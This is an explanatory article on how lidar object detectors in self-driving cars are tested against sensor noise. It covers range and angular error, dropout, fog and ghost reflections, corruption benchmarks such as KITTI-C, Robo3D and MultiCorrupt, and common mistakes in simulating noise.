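# Lidar object detection in self-driving cars under sensor noise: how it is tested and why it is hard to certify

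## How lidar detection works and where the noise comes from

Lidar (light detection and ranging) measures distance with laser light. On a self-driving car, a lidar sends out laser pulses in many directions and turns the echoes into a 3D picture of the road. A trained neural network, called the detector, finds the cars, cyclists and pedestrians in that picture and puts a box around each, so that the car can plan a path around them.

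Some of the distances a lidar measures are slightly wrong, some pulses never return, and fog, glass or another car's lidar can produce points where there is no solid object. Engineers call these errors sensor noise when they come from physics, weather or the sensor itself; deliberate attacks on a lidar are a separate field. A neural network contains no written rule for what counts as a pedestrian that someone could inspect, so evidence about how it behaves under noise has to come from tests or mathematical bounds. Both depend on which errors a lidar actually makes.

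### From a laser pulse to a point cloud

Most automotive lidars time a pulse directly. The sensor fires a pulse of a few nanoseconds, and a clock runs until the echo arrives. The distance follows from the formula in Guo (2025), in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*:

R = c · τ / 2

A lidar calculates the distance to an object as R = cτ/2, where c is the speed of light and τ is the time a light pulse takes to reach the object and return. The product is halved because the light travels the distance twice. An echo from a car 50 m away takes about 333 nanoseconds. A timing error of one nanosecond moves the point by 15 cm, so a lidar accurate to a few centimetres must time each echo to a fraction of a nanosecond.

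The clock stops when the voltage from a light detector crosses a threshold. In Guo's model, the threshold is five times the standard deviation of the background noise, which comes mostly from sunlight. Noise alone crosses it in fewer than 3 of every 10 million comparisons, and the circuit makes 400 comparisons while it waits for one echo. An echo whose peak just reaches the threshold stops the clock half the time, and Guo defines the sensor's maximum range as the distance at which this happens. A lower threshold would extend the range but produce more false points.

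The power of a lidar echo falls with the square of the distance to the object. It also depends on how reflective the surface is and how directly the beam hits it. Reflected sunlight does not weaken with distance in the same way, because the area of surface in the receiver's view grows as fast as the light from each part of it fades. So even on a clear day, the echo from a distant object stands out less from the background.

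A scan repeats this measurement in many directions. Hesai's *ATX Hybrid Solid-State Lidar User Manual* (2026) describes a current car sensor that uses a rotating mirror to sweep 116 laser channels across a 120° field of view ten times a second. Each channel takes a measurement every 0.08°, which makes 174,000 points per frame. Software converts the distance and two angles of each measurement into x, y and z coordinates and attaches a brightness value, producing a set of points called a point cloud.

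Because the beams fan out, the number of points on an object falls steeply with distance. At 50 m, neighbouring beams in the dense central band of the ATX are about 7 cm apart horizontally and 9 cm vertically, so the rear of a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high can receive around 440 points. This falls to about 110 points at 100 m and about 28 at 200 m. *Pattern-Aware Data Augmentation for LiDAR 3D Object Detection* (2021) uses the same geometry to imitate a car at 30 m by taking a car recorded at 15 m, removing every other scan line and thinning out the rest.

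Recorded data are even sparser. Researchers train and test most detectors on three public datasets: KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset. *MDT3D* (2023) lists the average number of points per labelled box for each.

| Dataset | Lidar | Car | Pedestrian | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 64 beams | 253 | 155 | 135 |
| nuScenes | 32 beams | 108 | 12 | 17 |
| Waymo | 64 beams | 530 | 91 | 163 |

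The number of lidar points on an object varies widely with its distance and size. *3D Object Detection From LiDAR Data Using Distance Dependent Feature Extraction* (2020) reports that a car at 43 m is already barely distinguishable in KITTI, whose lidar has 0.4° between scan lines. *AevaScenes* (Narasimhan, Vhavle and colleagues, 2026) reports that the count per object drops to single digits beyond about 150 m on the common benchmarks, though its own longer-range sensors still record 13 to 15 points per object between 200 and 400 m. Smaller road users return fewer points at the same distance. *MR-LiDAR* (Cui, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which used a 128-beam roadside lidar, reports about as many points on a bicycle at 20 m as on a car at 40 m. A distant pedestrian can therefore disappear from the data after losing ten points, a loss that matters little for a nearby car.

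### What the detector does with each point

*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) divides detectors into point-based, grid-based and hybrid designs. Grid-based detectors have mostly outperformed the others on the standard benchmarks. They cut space into cells, which are small 3D boxes called voxels or full-height columns called pillars. An encoder summarises the points in each occupied cell as a short list of numbers, and further layers combine neighbouring cells. A final stage, the head, outputs labelled bounding boxes with confidence scores.

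Noise enters the network at the encoder. When noise moves a point, it slightly changes the numbers for that point's cell, or changes two cells if the point crosses a boundary. If the cells are 10 cm wide, the beam runs along one axis of the grid and the distance error has a standard deviation of 3 cm, about a quarter of the points land in the wrong cell on average. Losing one point hardly matters in a cell with twenty others, but losing a cell's only point leaves it empty, and many networks skip empty cells. An extra point in mid-air fills a cell that should be empty.

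How a network pools points also affects its sensitivity to noise. PointPillars, an early pillar design, keeps only the largest value of each feature among the points in a pillar, so one stray point can set that value for the whole pillar. The newer PillarNeSt combines the maximum with an average, and a single stray point has less effect on the average.

Point-based detectors don't use a grid. They select a subset of points, gather the neighbours of each and pool their features. A common selection method repeatedly takes the point farthest from those already chosen. This spreads the sample evenly over the scene, but it also favours isolated points, and spurious returns are often isolated. Hybrid detectors combine grid features with features from individual points, so the same bad point can affect both.

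### How benchmarks score a detector

Scoring a detector requires deciding whether each predicted box counts as correct. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the volume shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total volume they cover together. If the predicted box for a 4 m long car is the right size but sits 0.5 m too far forward, the boxes share 3.5 m of length and together cover 4.5 m. The IoU is therefore 0.78, which passes KITTI's threshold of 0.7 for cars. The same error on a pedestrian box 0.8 m long gives 0.3 divided by 1.3, or 0.23, which is a clear miss.

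Other benchmarks match boxes by distance. nuScenes measures the distance between box centres on the ground, as Song, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*. Narasimhan and colleagues allow up to 2 m for vehicles and 1 m for pedestrians, so the misplaced pedestrian box would count as correct on their benchmark.

Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Both depend on how confident a prediction must be before it counts. Average precision (AP) removes that choice by going down the list of predictions from the most to the least confident. Here is an invented scene with four real cars and five predicted boxes:

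| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

AP averages the best precision available at each level of recall. Precision is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.5, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, and zero beyond that because the detector never finds the fourth car. The result is 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69.

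If noise lowers the confidence of the second car from 0.90 to 0.65, below that of the false detection, the detector still finds the same three cars, but AP falls to 0.63. If noise makes the detector miss that car, AP falls to 0.42. A drop in AP can therefore mean lost objects, a worse ranking of detections, or both.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all object classes. On clean nuScenes data, Chandorkar and colleagues list an mAP of 35.9% for PointPillars and 70.5% for FocalFormer3D, a more recent voxel design. Such scores leave out the hardest objects. Narasimhan and colleagues dropped every object with fewer than 5 points from the evaluation, and Cui and colleagues removed frames with fewer than 40 points on the target because annotators could not place a stable box around it.

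### Kinds of noise and their causes

Engineers can sort lidar errors by the component or condition that causes them. *Fault Detection, Isolation, Identification and Recovery (FDIIR) Methods for Automotive Perception Sensors* (Goelles, Schlager and Muckenhuber, 2020) reviews faults and ways to detect and recover from them. Sorting errors by their effect on the data is more useful for testing a detector, because the network receives only points. A dirty window and dark paint, for example, both remove points. *Bounded Graph Conditioning for LiDAR 3D Object Detection Under Sensor Degradation* lists practical failures in a similar way: sparse points, ghost points, wrong coordinates and calibration shifts.

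Range noise is random error in the distance along the beam. Background light and electronic noise add to the echo, so the voltage crosses the threshold slightly early or late. Data sheets describe the size of the error by accuracy, which is how far the average measurement lies from the true distance, and precision, which is how widely repeated measurements scatter (a sense unrelated to detection scores).

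*Mapless Online Detection of Dynamic Objects in 3D Lidar* (Yoon, Tang and Barfoot, 2018) gives a rated standard deviation below 2 cm for the HDL-64E, the older spinning sensor used to record KITTI. Velodyne's specification sheet for the *HDL-64E S3* gives a different quantity, a typical accuracy of ±2 cm. A footnote adds that at least 80% of the channels meet this figure in a test against a wall and that the rest stay within 5 cm. Hesai rates its current sensor, the ATX, at an accuracy of ±5 cm and a precision of 3 cm (one standard deviation). The ATX is much lighter than the HDL-64E, at 355 g against 12.7 kg, but its ratings are no better. A test that assumes a standard deviation of 2 cm for every lidar understates the rated scatter of the ATX by a third.

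Lidar error also varies with conditions. According to its data sheet, the accuracy of Velodyne's *VLP-16-HI-RES* depends on range, temperature and reflectivity. *LIBRE* (2020), which compared several lidars on the same targets, found that range error generally grew with distance and that some sensors performed poorly on highly reflective targets close by. Sunlight also adds scatter to the measurements. In *Performance Evaluation of MEMS-Based Automotive LiDAR Sensor and Its Simulation Model*, the distance error for a car at 20 m rose to 14.2 mm in daylight.

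Angular error puts a point at the right distance but in the wrong direction. Every channel of the ATX points slightly off its nominal direction, and each unit has a correction file that records the offsets. Errors remain if the file is inexact, or if vibration or heat shifts the sensor after calibration. Their effect grows with distance. An error of 0.1° moves a point by under 2 cm at 10 m and by 17 cm at 100 m. The car's movement during a sweep causes a related distortion. At 60 miles per hour, the car travels 2.7 m in a sweep of a tenth of a second, and software must correct each point for that movement.

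Dropout is the loss of points because too little light returns to the sensor. Liu, Farrell and Wandell (2021), in *ISETAuto*, attribute it to energy lost in the air, poorly reflecting surfaces and steep angles. Yoon and colleagues saw faulty returns mostly on dark vehicles, one of which nearly disappeared from the scan. Snow or mud on the sensor's window has a similar effect. Detection range varies widely between sensors. Hesai rates the ATX to 200 m on a surface that reflects 10% of the light, while the small lidar tested in *Development of High-Fidelity Automotive LiDAR Sensor Model with Standardized Interfaces* could not detect a plate of the same reflectivity beyond 30 m in daylight.

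Sunlight mainly affects echoes that are already near the detection threshold. Cui and colleagues compared matched day and night scans of cars up to about 80 m away and found median point counts within 4% of each other.

Moderate thinning of the point cloud does not always reduce detection accuracy much. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, average precision (AP) for vehicles was about 90% at the full density of a camera image, 87% with 1.5% of the samples and 64% with 0.2%. But they trained a new network at each density, so these results are weak evidence of how a network would perform if it first encountered missing points on the road.

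Spurious returns are points where no solid object exists. Some come from noise that crosses the threshold by chance. By Guo's figures, a frame of 174,000 pulses fired into clear sky would contain about 20 of them. Weather can add far more, because fog droplets, raindrops and snowflakes reflect light. In *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors*, Linnhoff, Hofrichter and colleagues (2022) ran a lidar at a fixed site over a long period and compared the number of detections in the air with simultaneous weather measurements. A spurious return can also replace a real one. The ATX reports a single echo per pulse, by default the strongest, so if the fog reflects more strongly than the car behind it, the sensor reports the fog instead of the car.

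The edges of objects also produce false points. A laser beam commonly widens by about a thousandth of the distance it travels, so it is about 10 cm wide at 100 m. If half the beam hits a car's edge and half hits the wall behind it, the sensor may report a point in the empty space between them.

Ghost points arise when light bounces off a mirror-like surface between the sensor and an object. Suppose a pulse hits a shop window 10 m away, bounces to a parked car 15 m from the window and returns the same way. The lidar measures 25 m and calculates position as if the path were straight, so it places part of the car 15 m behind the glass. The point can look plausible because it comes from a real car, even though its position is wrong. Hesai offers optional filters for several kinds of false point, including edge points and multiple reflections, and leaves users to assess the risk of turning them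 on.

Interference occurs when a lidar receives a pulse from another lidar while waiting for its own echo. A foreign pulse that arrives one microsecond after the sensor fires produces a false point at 150 m. Some lidars instead send a continuous beam of changing frequency and compare the returning light with a copy of that beam, which largely avoids the problem. Guo describes these lidars as immune to interference, as do Narasimhan and colleagues. *AevaScenes* supports the claim only with example scenes, and four of its five authors work for the company that makes the sensors.

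Brightness error changes the reflectivity value attached to each point but not the point's position. The strength of the raw echo depends on distance and angle as well as on the material. A matt surface tilted by 60° returns half as much light as one facing the sensor. Manufacturers correct for some of this. Velodyne describes the brightness values of its VLP-16 as independent of distance, and *Radiometric fingerprinting of object surfaces using mobile laser scanning* (2026) set out to check the sensor's calibration in the laboratory with strips that reflect 4.3, 20, 53 and 90% of the light, at varying distances and angles. Brightness error matters only for detectors that use brightness as an input, as many do.

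### Independent and shared errors

Two errors of the same size can do very different damage, depending on whether each point has its own error or many points have the same one. Let σ be the standard deviation of the independent error, b an error common to all points on an object, and n the number of points. The typical error of the object's average distance is then:

√(σ²/n + b²)

With the ATX's 3 cm precision, averaging over 100 points on a car reduces the independent part of the range error to 0.3 cm. With 10 points it is about 1 cm. A common error of 5 cm stays at 5 cm regardless of the number of points. Neither error would push a car's box below an IoU of 0.7 if the detector simply fitted a box to the points. Any harm from realistic range noise must therefore come through its effect on the network's features and confidence scores, and a test has to measure that effect.

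Most kinds of noise have an independent and a shared part:

| Noise | Independent from point to point | Shared across points or over time |
|---|---|---|
| Range noise | Timing jitter | Offset of a channel; drift with temperature |
| Angular error | Small pointing jitter | Calibration error; shifted mount |
| Dropout | Echoes near the threshold | Dark paint; dirty window; fog |
| Spurious returns | Chance triggers | Fog bank; spray behind a truck |
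| Ghost points | Very little | Whole mirrored objects that persist from scan to scan |
| Interference | Exact distance of each false point | Concentrated where fields of view overlap |
| Brightness error | Detector noise | Calibration; wet or tilted surfaces |

*Characterization of a RS-LiDAR for 3D Perception* (2017) found both drift and random scatter in a lidar that was started cold and aimed at a white wall 1.45 m away. The measured distance fell by more than 5 mm in the first 15 minutes, while the random scatter stayed the same throughout. Averaging successive scans would have reduced the scatter but not the drift.

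False points also differ in how long they persist. *High-Altitude Structural Landmark Perception and Crosstalk Filtering Using Multiple LiDARs* identifies interference by checking whether a suspicious point lies where two lidars' fields of view overlap and fails to reappear over several sweeps. A reflection in a shop window reappears in every sweep while the lidar, the window and the reflected object stay aligned, so a check for persistence alone would accept it as a real object.

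## Adding measurement errors to recorded scans

Engineers usually test a detector against these errors by using software to add them to scans that people have already labelled. Recording new scans in bad conditions costs more and makes the result harder to interpret. Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* that bad-weather datasets come from different cities, vehicles and sensors than the large training datasets, so a drop in accuracy could be due to the weather or to those differences. A corrupted copy of a scan differs from the original only in the added error.

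The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the error, for example random scatter in the measured distance.
2. Choose its unit and distribution, for example a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3 cm.
3. Draw a random error for every point and apply it to a copy of the scan. Testers normally use the validation set, which is labelled data kept out of training, and save the random seed so that others can reproduce the result.
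4. Keep the labelled boxes where they are, because the real car or pedestrian has not moved. Then run the detector on both copies and compare the scores.

A recorded scan already contains noise from the sensor that made it, and the variances of independent errors add. KITTI's lidar has a rated standard deviation of just under 2 cm, so adding 3 cm of noise brings the total to about √(2² + 3²) = 3.6 cm. To imitate a sensor with 3 cm of noise, a tester would add only about 2.2 cm.

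### Formulas for common errors

In the table, x stands for a measured value, such as a coordinate or a distance, and x′ for its corrupted version. N(0, σ²) is a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and U(−a, a) is a uniform distribution between −a and a.

| Error | Formula | What the tester sets |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | x′ = x + ε, with ε from N(0, σ²) | σ |
| Uniform noise | x′ = x + ε, with ε from U(−a, a) | a |
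| Impulse noise | x′ = x + d or x − d for a share q of the points | q and the fixed step d |
| Random dropout | Delete each point with probability p | p |
| Beam loss | Delete every point from m chosen laser channels | m |
| Crosstalk | x′ = x + ξ, with ξ from N(0, s²), for a share k of the points | k and s, with s in metres |

Gaussian noise is stronger than uniform noise of the same nominal size, because that size is the standard deviation of Gaussian noise but the maximum error of uniform noise. Uniform noise between −a and a has a standard deviation of a/√3, so a bound of 10 cm gives a standard deviation of only 5.8 cm. Gaussian noise also has no upper limit, and in a scan of 110,000 points, about 300 distance errors will exceed three standard deviations.

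Dropout and beam loss can remove the same share of points but have very different effects. Suppose a 32-beam lidar records 12 points on a pedestrian, all from two beams. If the tester drops each point independently with probability 0.75, all 12 disappear with probability 0.75¹², or about 3%. If the tester instead removes 24 of the 32 beams at random, both beams disappear with probability (24 × 23)/(32 × 31), or about 56%.

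The crosstalk formula imitates interference from another lidar by moving existing points several metres, so every false point replaces a real one. This suits a sensor that reports a single return per pulse, but it cannot add false points in directions where the original scan had no return, such as open sky.

### Noise along the beam and along the axes

The formula for Gaussian noise leaves open which values to change. A tester can add a separate error to each of x, y and z:

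(x′, y′, z′) = (x + ε₁, y + ε₂, z + ε₃)

Or the tester can add one error to the measured distance r = √(x² + y² + z²) and leave the direction alone:

(x′, y′, z′) = (x, y, z) · (1 + ε/r)

For example, a point at x = 40 m, y = 30 m and z = 0 is 50 m from the sensor. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 cm, the random draws might be +6, −12 and +10 cm along the x, y and z axes, and −12 cm along the beam.

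| | Recorded | Noise on x, y and z | Noise along the beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 40.00 m | 40.06 m | 39.90 m |
| y | 30.00 m | 29.88 m | 29.93 m |
| z | 0.00 m | 0.10 m | 0.00 m |
| Distance | 50.00 m | 49.98 m | 49.88 m |
| Horizontal angle | 36.87° | 36.72° | 36.87° |
| Vertical angle | 0.00° | 0.11° | 0.00° |

Noise added along the beam changes only the distance, so the sensor could have recorded the resulting point. Noise added to the x, y and z coordinates also changes the point's direction. KITTI's lidar has 0.4° between scan lines, so a point shifted 0.11° above its line falls in a gap where the sensor never fires. The ATX takes a measurement every 0.08°, so a sideways shift of 0.15° moves a point by almost two measurements. The point can end up in a direction that already has another point, even though the sensor reports only one echo per pulse.

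A real lidar's pointing error is roughly the same angle at every distance. A sideways shift of 10 cm is an angle of 0.57° at 10 m but only 0.11° at 50 m, so adding equal noise to the x, y and z coordinates of every point simulates a sensor whose pointing error is largest for the nearest objects.

Range noise and noise added to the x, y and z coordinates differ most in their effect on the road surface. For a lidar mounted 1.8 m above a flat road, a range error of 10 cm at 50 m changes the height of a road point by less than 4 mm, because the beam runs almost parallel to the ground. Coordinate noise moves the same point up or down by about 10 cm and makes the road look rough. For a given σ, both methods produce the same scatter in distance, but coordinate noise also scatters points sideways and vertically. If a detector fails under coordinate noise, the tester therefore cannot conclude that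 range error caused the failure.

*Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) represents sensor faults as errors in distance and angle, and the effects of rough or dark surfaces as errors in x, y and z. Its whole-scene noise therefore changes only the distance, with a standard deviation of 4 to 12 cm, while its noise on individual objects changes all three coordinates.

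Simulators that generate scans from a virtual scene can more easily add errors that follow the beam's path. The lidar code of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, adds Gaussian noise along the line from the sensor to the point (*RayCastLidar.cpp*). The default standard deviation is zero, so a tester who does not change it gets no range noise. TIER IV's AWSIM simulator applies Gaussian noise before it traces the rays, so a misdirected ray still ends on a surface in the scene. A tester cannot do this with a recorded scan, because the scan has no measurements between the beams.

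Noise along the beam also has to be added before scans are merged. Detectors for nuScenes commonly combine the current scan with nine earlier ones, corrected for the car's movement, but the example code from Dong and colleagues adds corruption after this merge. At 60 miles per hour and 20 scans a second, the car was 12 m further back during the oldest scan, so a line from its current position to a point in that scan is not the path the laser took.

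### The recipes of KITTI-C, Robo3D and MultiCorrupt

Most of the recipes in current use come from three benchmarks. Dong and colleagues designed 27 corruptions for lidar and cameras, each with five severity levels, and applied them to the validation sets of KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo to create KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. KITTI-C uses 24 of the corruptions, so it contains 120 altered versions of the validation set and takes up more than 750 GB.

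*Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines eight lidar corruptions at three levels (light, moderate and heavy). *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines ten corruptions, also at three levels, for detectors that combine lidar with cameras, and applies them all to nuScenes. The table compares the settings for measurement errors, from the mildest level to the strongest.

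| | KITTI-C | Robo3D | MultiCorrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise on each point (σ) | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 cm | KITTI: 4, 8, 10 cm; nuScenes: 20, 30, 40 cm | 6, 10, 13 cm |
| Points deleted at random | 6, 12, 18, 24, 30% | 75, 85, 95%, on vehicles and cycles only | 70, 80, 90% |
| Beam loss | None | KITTI: 48, 32, 16 of 64 beams; nuScenes: 24, 16, 8 of 32 | 16, 8, 4 of 32 beams left |
| Crosstalk (share of points moved) | 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6, 2% | KITTI: 0.6, 0.8, 1%; nuScenes: 3, 7, 12% | None |

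KITTI-C also includes uniform noise, in the same five sizes as its Gaussian noise, and impulse noise, which affects between one point in 30 and one in 10. Crosstalk moves points by random distances with a standard deviation of 3 m. Object-level Gaussian noise, also 2 to 10 cm, affects only the points inside labelled boxes. Dong and colleagues include it to represent distortions caused by an object's material or by something partly hiding it. Testers can use it to check whether a detector fails because the object looks different or because its surroundings do.

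Severity levels are not comparable between benchmarks. The strongest random dropout in KITTI-C removes 30% of the points, and the mildest in MultiCorrupt removes 70%. On nuScenes, the strongest point noise labelled "motion blur" is 13 cm in MultiCorrupt and 40 cm in Robo3D. Kong and colleagues also use the names KITTI-C and nuScenes-C for their own corrupted datasets, so a score "on nuScenes-C" is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which dataset it refers to.

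Papers published in 2026 still rely on these recipes. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) uses the datasets from Dong and colleagues and averages results over all five severity levels. *HilDA* (2026), which studies pre-training for lidar networks, uses Robo3D's nuScenes-C and averages over three levels. *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) also uses Robo3D, but for networks that label each point instead of drawing boxes. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) takes six lidar corruptions from Robo3D and reports results at the heavy level. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) keeps the three levels of MultiCorrupt.

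Shared recipes let researchers compare a new detector with older ones, but any weakness in the original settings carries over into later work. Comparisons also depend on how each paper uses the severity levels. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes one fixed corrupted copy of each clean scan, using six corruption types at level 4 of 5, and scores the mixture in a single pass. Its result covers that mixture at only one level, so it cannot be compared with an average over five levels.

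### How the levels compare with real sensors

KITTI-C adds Gaussian noise at five levels, from 2 cm to 10 cm. The lowest level is about the rated scatter of the lidar that recorded KITTI. For the ATX lidar, which has a rated precision of 3 cm, the levels range from two-thirds of the rating to just over three times it. Only the first one or two levels therefore resemble a sensor working normally, and the upper levels represent a faulty sensor or a deliberate stress test.

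In *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection*, Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) wanted to test a lidar that is working normally, so their framework, SORBET, moves each point by at most 2 cm in x, y and z combined. This limit is much tighter than the 2 cm standard deviation at KITTI-C's mildest level. If each coordinate gets its own Gaussian draw, about 80% of the points at that level move more than 2 cm.

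The limit is also below the rated accuracies that Pham and colleagues quote, which are 3 cm for the Ouster OS2 and 5 cm for the HDL-64E. A sensor with the ATX's precision would be off by more than 2 cm in about half of its distance measurements. Developers can therefore hardly blame a failure within SORBET's limit on unrealistically strong noise, but a pass shows only that the detector tolerates less scatter than some current sensors produce.

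SORBET includes other small disturbances. One removes 1 in every 10,000 points (about 11 per scan), a rate taken from a sensor manual. Others remove 60% of an object's points, as if its paint had changed from white to black, or increase their number by 67%.

### Common mistakes

Severity levels often have no physical meaning. In Robo3D, light motion blur is 4 cm on KITTI and 20 cm on SemanticKITTI, although both datasets come from the same model of lidar. KITTI-C's developers instead adjusted its levels so that a person could still detect the objects in nearly every corruption. This is a sensible check on the data, but it does not measure how often such noise occurs on the road.

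Some simulated errors are even harder to relate to real conditions. In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) imitate fog, snow and rain in lidar data by removing points, stretching the point cloud unevenly, deforming parts of it and adding stray points. Stretching a point cloud has no obvious equivalent in millimetres of rain per hour. Beemelmanns and colleagues instead define their fog levels by approximate visibilities of 300, 150 and 50 m.

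The meaning of a severity level can also be ambiguous. Kong and colleagues describe 48, 32 and 16 as the number of beams dropped from a 64-beam lidar at the light, moderate and heavy levels, which, read literally, makes the heavy level the mildest. The order makes sense if the numbers are beams kept. Anyone who reuses the method should count the beams left in the files and report that number, and give every other setting in centimetres, metres or percent.

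Another common mistake is to give each point its own error when real errors are shared, since independent errors largely cancel out over an object and a common offset does not. To imitate a calibration error, a tester can draw one offset b for a whole channel or object and add it to every point's own error:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + b + εᵢ

If the real fault would cause a constant offset, the simulated offset should also stay the same from scan to scan. Pham and colleagues include a version of shared error in which all the selected points on an object move in the same direction. KITTI-C's moving-object corruption also uses shared error. It divides each labelled box into three parts, then moves the third forward by a set distance of 20 to 60 cm and the second by half that distance.

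Robo3D and MultiCorrupt simulate motion blur from the vehicle's movement by adding independent Gaussian noise to the points, but real movement distorts a scan smoothly. At 60 miles per hour, a car moves only about 2 mm between neighbouring columns of points in an ATX scan. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm typically shifts neighbouring points by about 14 cm relative to each other along each axis, which breaks up flat surfaces that real movement would only stretch or slant.

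Adding range errors to a scan raises the question of whether to adjust each point's brightness too, since many detectors use it as an input. CARLA calculates brightness before adding range noise and does not update it afterwards. This hardly matters for small errors, since moving a point from 50 m to 50.1 m would weaken the raw echo by only 0.4%. But a crosstalk recipe might move a point from 20 m to 23 m, which would weaken the echo by 24%. Brightness visibly falls with range in a real point cloud shown by NVIDIA, although some sensors correct for distance before reporting brightness.

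Changing brightness values without accounting for their scale can be worse than leaving them alone. The crosstalk formula of Kong and colleagues adds random offsets with the same standard deviation to the three coordinates and to brightness. KITTI stores brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 and nuScenes on a scale from 0 to 255, so an offset of 1 covers the whole range in KITTI but is barely noticeable in nuScenes. Comparing the brightness values before and after corruption quickly shows how a tool has changed them.

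Random dropout removes points regardless of brightness, whereas real lidars lose points on dark and distant surfaces first. CARLA drops 45% of points at random by default, then partly reproduces the real pattern by dropping dim points more often, up to 40% of those with zero brightness. But it calculates brightness from distance alone, so a black car and a white van at the same distance lose points at the same rate.

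Finally, heavy dropout can delete every point on an object while leaving its label in place. MultiCorrupt's strongest level removes 90% of points. Pedestrians in nuScenes average 12 points, and a pedestrian with 12 points would lose all of them with probability 0.9¹², or 28%. No lidar detector can find such a pedestrian from that scan alone, but the benchmark still counts a miss.

Kong and colleagues leave the boxes unchanged, even when no lidar points remain in them, because the objects are still there in the real world. The KITTI-C team considered deleting the labels of invisible objects but kept them, partly because a detector that also uses cameras might still find the objects. Keeping the labels suits a safety assessment, since a pedestrian the lidar missed matters as much as any other, but in a comparison of two networks it only adds misses that neither could have avoided. A tester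 can serve both purposes by counting the points left in each box, then reporting the number of empty boxes and the score with and without them.

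## Simulating false reflections from weather and glass

Errors from fog, snow and glass depend on what each beam hits, so a tester cannot simulate them by adding the same kind of random error to every point. In dense fog, a beam aimed at a wall 10 m away usually still measures the wall, while a beam aimed down an empty road may return a point from the fog itself. Simulators of these effects calculate which of each beam's echoes the sensor would have recorded.

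### How a simulator chooses an echo

Most simulators imitate a sensor that reports only the strongest echo from each pulse, as the ATX does by default. If no echo stands out from the background noise, the sensor records nothing.

The lidar equation gives the strength of each echo. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, use this form:

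P(R) = C ∫ P_T(t) · H(R − ct/2) dt, for t from 0 to 2R/c

P(R) is the power received at the moment that corresponds to distance R, P_T(t) is the shape of the pulse over time, and C is a constant of the sensor. H describes the air and surfaces the pulse meets. The integral accounts for the pulse's length, which means the receiver collects light from a stretch of the path at any one moment.

For one solid surface at distance R₀, the peak of the echo is:

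P_object = C · P₀ · β₀ · exp(−2αR₀) / R₀²

Here P₀ is the peak power of the pulse and β₀ is the reflectivity of the surface. The attenuation coefficient α is the rate per metre at which the air removes light from the beam. The exponent contains a 2 because the light crosses the fog twice. In clear air α is zero, so the signal weakens only with the square of the distance.

### A worked example in fog

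Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the light remains after a one-way trip. Setting exp(−αV) = 0.05 gives V = (ln 20)/α, or about 3/α. MultiCorrupt's fog levels of 300, 150 and 50 m therefore correspond to an α of about 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06 per metre.

With α = 0.06, an object 30 m away returns exp(−2 × 0.06 × 30) = exp(−3.6) = 2.7% of the light it would return in clear air. Whether the sensor still records the object depends on the fog's own echo:

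P_fog = C · P₀ · β · (the highest value of I(R) between the sensor and the object)

The backscattering coefficient β describes how strongly the fog sends light back. I(R) adds up the light returned by all the fog that the pulse illuminates at once, which in this model is a stretch about 6 m deep. Nearby fog contributes most to the sum because its light weakens least on the way back.

The algorithm handles each recorded point in four steps:

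1. Read the point's distance R₀ and brightness i.
2. Multiply i by exp(−2αR₀) to get the object's brightness in fog.
3. Calculate the fog's echo every 10 cm along the beam and take the highest value.
4. If the fog's echo is stronger, move the point towards the sensor, to the fog's peak, and give it the fog's brightness. Otherwise, leave the point in place and only dim it.

A random factor between ½ and 2 spreads out the moved points, which would otherwise form a circle around the car. The table applies the published settings to fog with 50 m visibility. It assumes that the receiver's field of view covers the whole beam from 1 m outwards, since manufacturers do not publish where full coverage begins.

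| Distance of object | Light left after the round trip | Object's echo divided by fog's echo | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 30% | about 300 | Object |
| 20 m | 9% | about 20 | Object |
| 30 m | 2.7% | about 3 | Object |
| 40 m | 0.8% | about 0.5 | Fog |
| 50 m | 0.25% | about 0.1 | Fog |

Objects more than about 36 m away lose all their points, and closer objects lose none. The lost points reappear within about 10 m of the sensor.

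This sharp boundary is partly an artefact. The algorithm uses the same β₀ for every surface and estimates the pulse's strength from the point's brightness, so the brightness appears in both echoes and cancels out when they are compared. As in CARLA, a vehicle's colour therefore doesn't affect the distance at which it vanishes. Under the lidar equation, however, if a white van vanished at 36 m, a black car with an eighth of its reflectivity would vanish at about 25 m.

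The algorithm also never deletes a point and never adds one for a beam that returned nothing in the clear scan. In a real foggy scan that Hahner and colleagues show, most false points lie on the side of the road with open space behind the guardrail, and few lie on the side with a hill. Many beams into open space return nothing in clear weather, so the simulator has no point to move into the fog. A simulated scan can therefore contain too few false points in the directions where real fog produces most of them.

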